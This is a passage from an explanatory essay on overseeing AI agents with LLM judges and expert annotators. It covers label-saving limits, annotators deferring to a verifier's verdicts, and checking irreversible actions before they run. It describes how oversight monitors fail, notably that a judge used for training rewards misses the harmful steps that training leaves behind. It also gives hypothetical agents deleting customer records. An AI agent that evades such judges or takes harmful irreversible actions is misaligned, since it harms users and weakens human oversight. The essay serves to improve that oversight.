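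- **The developer samples at random.** Over-sampling some groups can help, but in experiments by Dorner and colleagues the judge rarely saved more than half of the labels that ordinary stratified sampling would need.
- **The estimate must be unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes.** A method that assumes in advance how bad the judge can be may need fewer labels, but it gives a wrong answer if the assumption is wrong.

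Having the judge give scores between 0 and 1 instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, but the limit still held when the judge was weaker than the model it judged. In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the factor stayed below two in nearly every case. The clear exception was leading models of the time judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B. These models are old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the agent.

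Agent steps are often easier to judge than to produce, since a judge may have the shop's policy, the database records and the rest of the run. Across τ²-bench, Gemini 3 Flash misjudged 16.6% of steps, while about a third of the agents' steps were not correct, which would put the limit at four or more. In successful runs, however, Fan and colleagues' annotators marked 89.3% of steps as correct. If Gemini's accuracy in these runs were no higher than its overall 83.4%, the limit would be two. A given judge can therefore save fewer expert labels as agents improve.

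This matters most for a company's strongest agent, because the company has no stronger model to annotate its steps. It can use the same model or a weaker one as the judge, and can try to make judging easier by supplying evidence. If that fails, getting the precision of 1,000 expert-labelled steps still takes at least 500 expert labels. Having the judge read ten times as many runs then can't make oversight ten times cheaper.

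A correction for one agent also can't safely be reused for another, so each new agent needs its own expert sample. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement can overrate one agent by up to ten points and underrate another by the same amount. The judge could therefore rank two agents in the wrong order even if their true scores differ by almost 20 points.

The theorem doesn't cover how useful the labels are for training, or how well the judge finds individual bad steps for a person to review. If 100 of 1,000 steps are bad, a judge that flags all 100 and wrongly flags 100 others cuts the steps to review to 200, even though it less than doubles the value of the expert sample.

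### What happens when experts see the model's labels

Checking labels this way depends on the experts giving their own opinions. Showing them the model's label first would save time, and Huang and colleagues' annotation software does this. The software records whether each answer came from a person or the model, and it never replaces a person's decision with the model's suggestion. But when a person agrees with the model, the record doesn't show whether they reached the same answer independently or deferred to it.

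In AgentProcessBench, new annotators who saw no model suggestions matched the original labels on 84.06% of steps. The original annotators, who had seen suggestions, agreed with each other on 89.1%. This five-point gap probably understates the difference between the two groups, because Fan and colleagues compared the new annotators with labels settled in discussion, which are usually easier to match than another annotator's. If the original annotators made independent mistakes and the labels they settled on are right, each of them would have matched those labels on about 94% of steps, ten points more than the new annotators did.

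The gap alone doesn't show whether the suggestions prevented mistakes or biased both original annotators in the same direction, and the two groups may also have differed in skill. To find out more, one could take the steps where the two groups disagree and count how often the original label matches a suggestion that an additional expert, working without suggestions, considers wrong.

For CUAVerifierBench, Rosset and colleagues had the same annotators judge each run before and after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning. Their agreement with the verifier on outcomes rose from a kappa of 0.39 to 0.63. The annotators changed 34 outcome judgements (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure.

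Many of the changes were probably corrections. One annotator described a run in which the agent was asked to list maps of Brooklyn neighbourhoods. It found the right page and extracted the names, but never gave the list to the user. In another run, the agent listed services at UPS pick-up points that sounded normal but appeared nowhere in the screenshots. The annotator had relied on general knowledge instead. Anyone can check mistakes like these against the run. The annotators also didn't accept all of the verifier's verdicts. After the second round, the verifier still rejected 35% of the runs that people considered successful, down from 62%.

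But the figures would look much the same if the annotators had deferred to the verifier. They saw an argument for only one side, and 33 of their 34 changes moved towards the verifier. If the verifier's reasoning had simply drawn attention to clear mistakes, the annotators should also have come to agree more with each other. They improved only slightly, disagreeing on 22 of 106 runs before they read the same reasoning and 18 after. Their kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53, mostly because they labelled fewer runs as successes, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

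The changes were probably a mixture of real corrections and deference to the verifier, with real corrections making up a large part. In any case, the 0.63 isn't independent evidence that the verifier is accurate. On balance, about 14% of all judgements moved from success to failure, far more than the sampling margin in the example above. A developer could separate the two effects by showing annotators a deliberately wrong verdict, with plausible reasoning, for some of the runs. If they changed their minds nearly as often on those runs as on the others, deference would be the main cause.

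Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared ten forms of help for people checking the accuracy of factual sentences written by a model, rather than labels on agents' steps. Showing the model's label, confidence and explanation made people rely on it too much. Showing only search results and quoted evidence helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. As people gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping, and forms of help that pointed more strongly to an answer made them less accurate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, warns that people who receive a persuasive explanation might always defer to it, which would make asking them pointless.

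These results support having experts label the sample in two rounds. In the first, they work without help, and only these labels go into the estimate. In the second, the developer shows them the steps where their labels differ from the model's, along with the relevant screenshots or tool results but not the model's verdict. Experts can then correct their oversights, and the developer can keep both sets of labels to see how much the help changed them.

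### Which steps to send to experts

In addition to checking the random sample, experts can correct the labels most likely to be wrong. The simplest way to find these is to look for disagreement between models. *ReCast* used this method to select 384 of 1,496 failed runs, about a quarter, for people to review.

The model's confidence is another signal, if the developer measures it well. Jain and colleagues had their model judge each sentence 50 times and used the share of answers that matched its majority answer as its confidence. This share was 62% or lower for 280 of the 1,918 sentences. On those 280, the model was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide only those sentences gave the following results.

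| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People only, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| Model only | 87.7% |
| Model, with people on low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the evidence | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the model overall but still improved the result, because they decided only where the model was weak. The gain depends on the model's confidence reflecting its accuracy, and on people not struggling with the same items as the model. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these sentences, so the gain on new sentences would probably be a little smaller. Their raters were members of the public with no particular skill in checking facts, so experts might add more.

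Neither signal finds mistakes that the models share and make confidently, so experts should also get some steps that raised no doubt.

The third signal is whether the action can be undone. Fan and colleagues point out that an agent can't take back an email sent in error or restore an essential file it has deleted, whereas a mathematician can cross out a wrong line. A program can list every call that sends, deletes, pays or publishes. It doesn't rely on a model to decide whether a step looks suspicious, so the judge's mistakes don't affect the list.

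The developer can't simply add steps selected in these ways to the random sample, because those steps contain more errors than the rest. If experts label every selected step, the developer can count the errors in those steps directly and use the random sample only to estimate the errors in the remaining steps.

### Why oversight needs a stricter check than training

Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 steps are seriously harmful, such as deleting a customer's records. A judge flags 95 of them and 1% of the other steps, about 1,100 in total. This judge is excellent for choosing examples for an agent to imitate. Dropping everything it flags removes about 1% of the data and leaves five harmful examples among nearly 99,000. A few more or fewer harmful examples would hardly matter, unless they follow a pattern that the agent can learn.

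For someone overseeing the agent at work, the five missed steps mean that five customers are without their records. A good average score doesn't make up for that, and a good score on ordinary steps is no evidence that the labels are accurate on steps like these.

A random sample is also of little use for finding such steps. A sample of 500 would have a 61% chance of containing none of the 100. If experts found no harmful step in 500, there could still be as many as about 600 among the 100,000. Experts would have to label about 30,000 steps and find none harmful to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 step in 10,000 is harmful.

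Checking the risky actions separately is far more efficient. Suppose a program finds that 2,000 of the steps delete, send or pay for something. If experts check 500 of these at random and find nothing harmful, at most about 12 of the 2,000 are likely to be harmful. The same number of expert labels has lowered the upper limit for these actions from hundreds to about 12. This check doesn't cover other kinds of harm, such as a false statement about a medicine's dose, unless the program also looks for them, so its list of risky actions has to include every kind of step that could do serious damage.

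A developer can correct a training label a month later and train again, but labelling a deletion after it happens doesn't restore the records. Actions that can't be undone have to be checked beforehand, by pausing the agent until a person approves the action or it passes a strict rule. This is practical only if the list of such actions is short.

A judge that supplied an agent's training rewards is also a poor choice for overseeing that agent. Training will have removed many of the bad steps that the judge flags and left those it misses. The same judge may catch 95% of harmful steps before training and far fewer afterwards. Overseeing the trained agent therefore requires a different judge and a new sample of steps from the agent's runs, labelled by experts and including steps that the old judge accepted.
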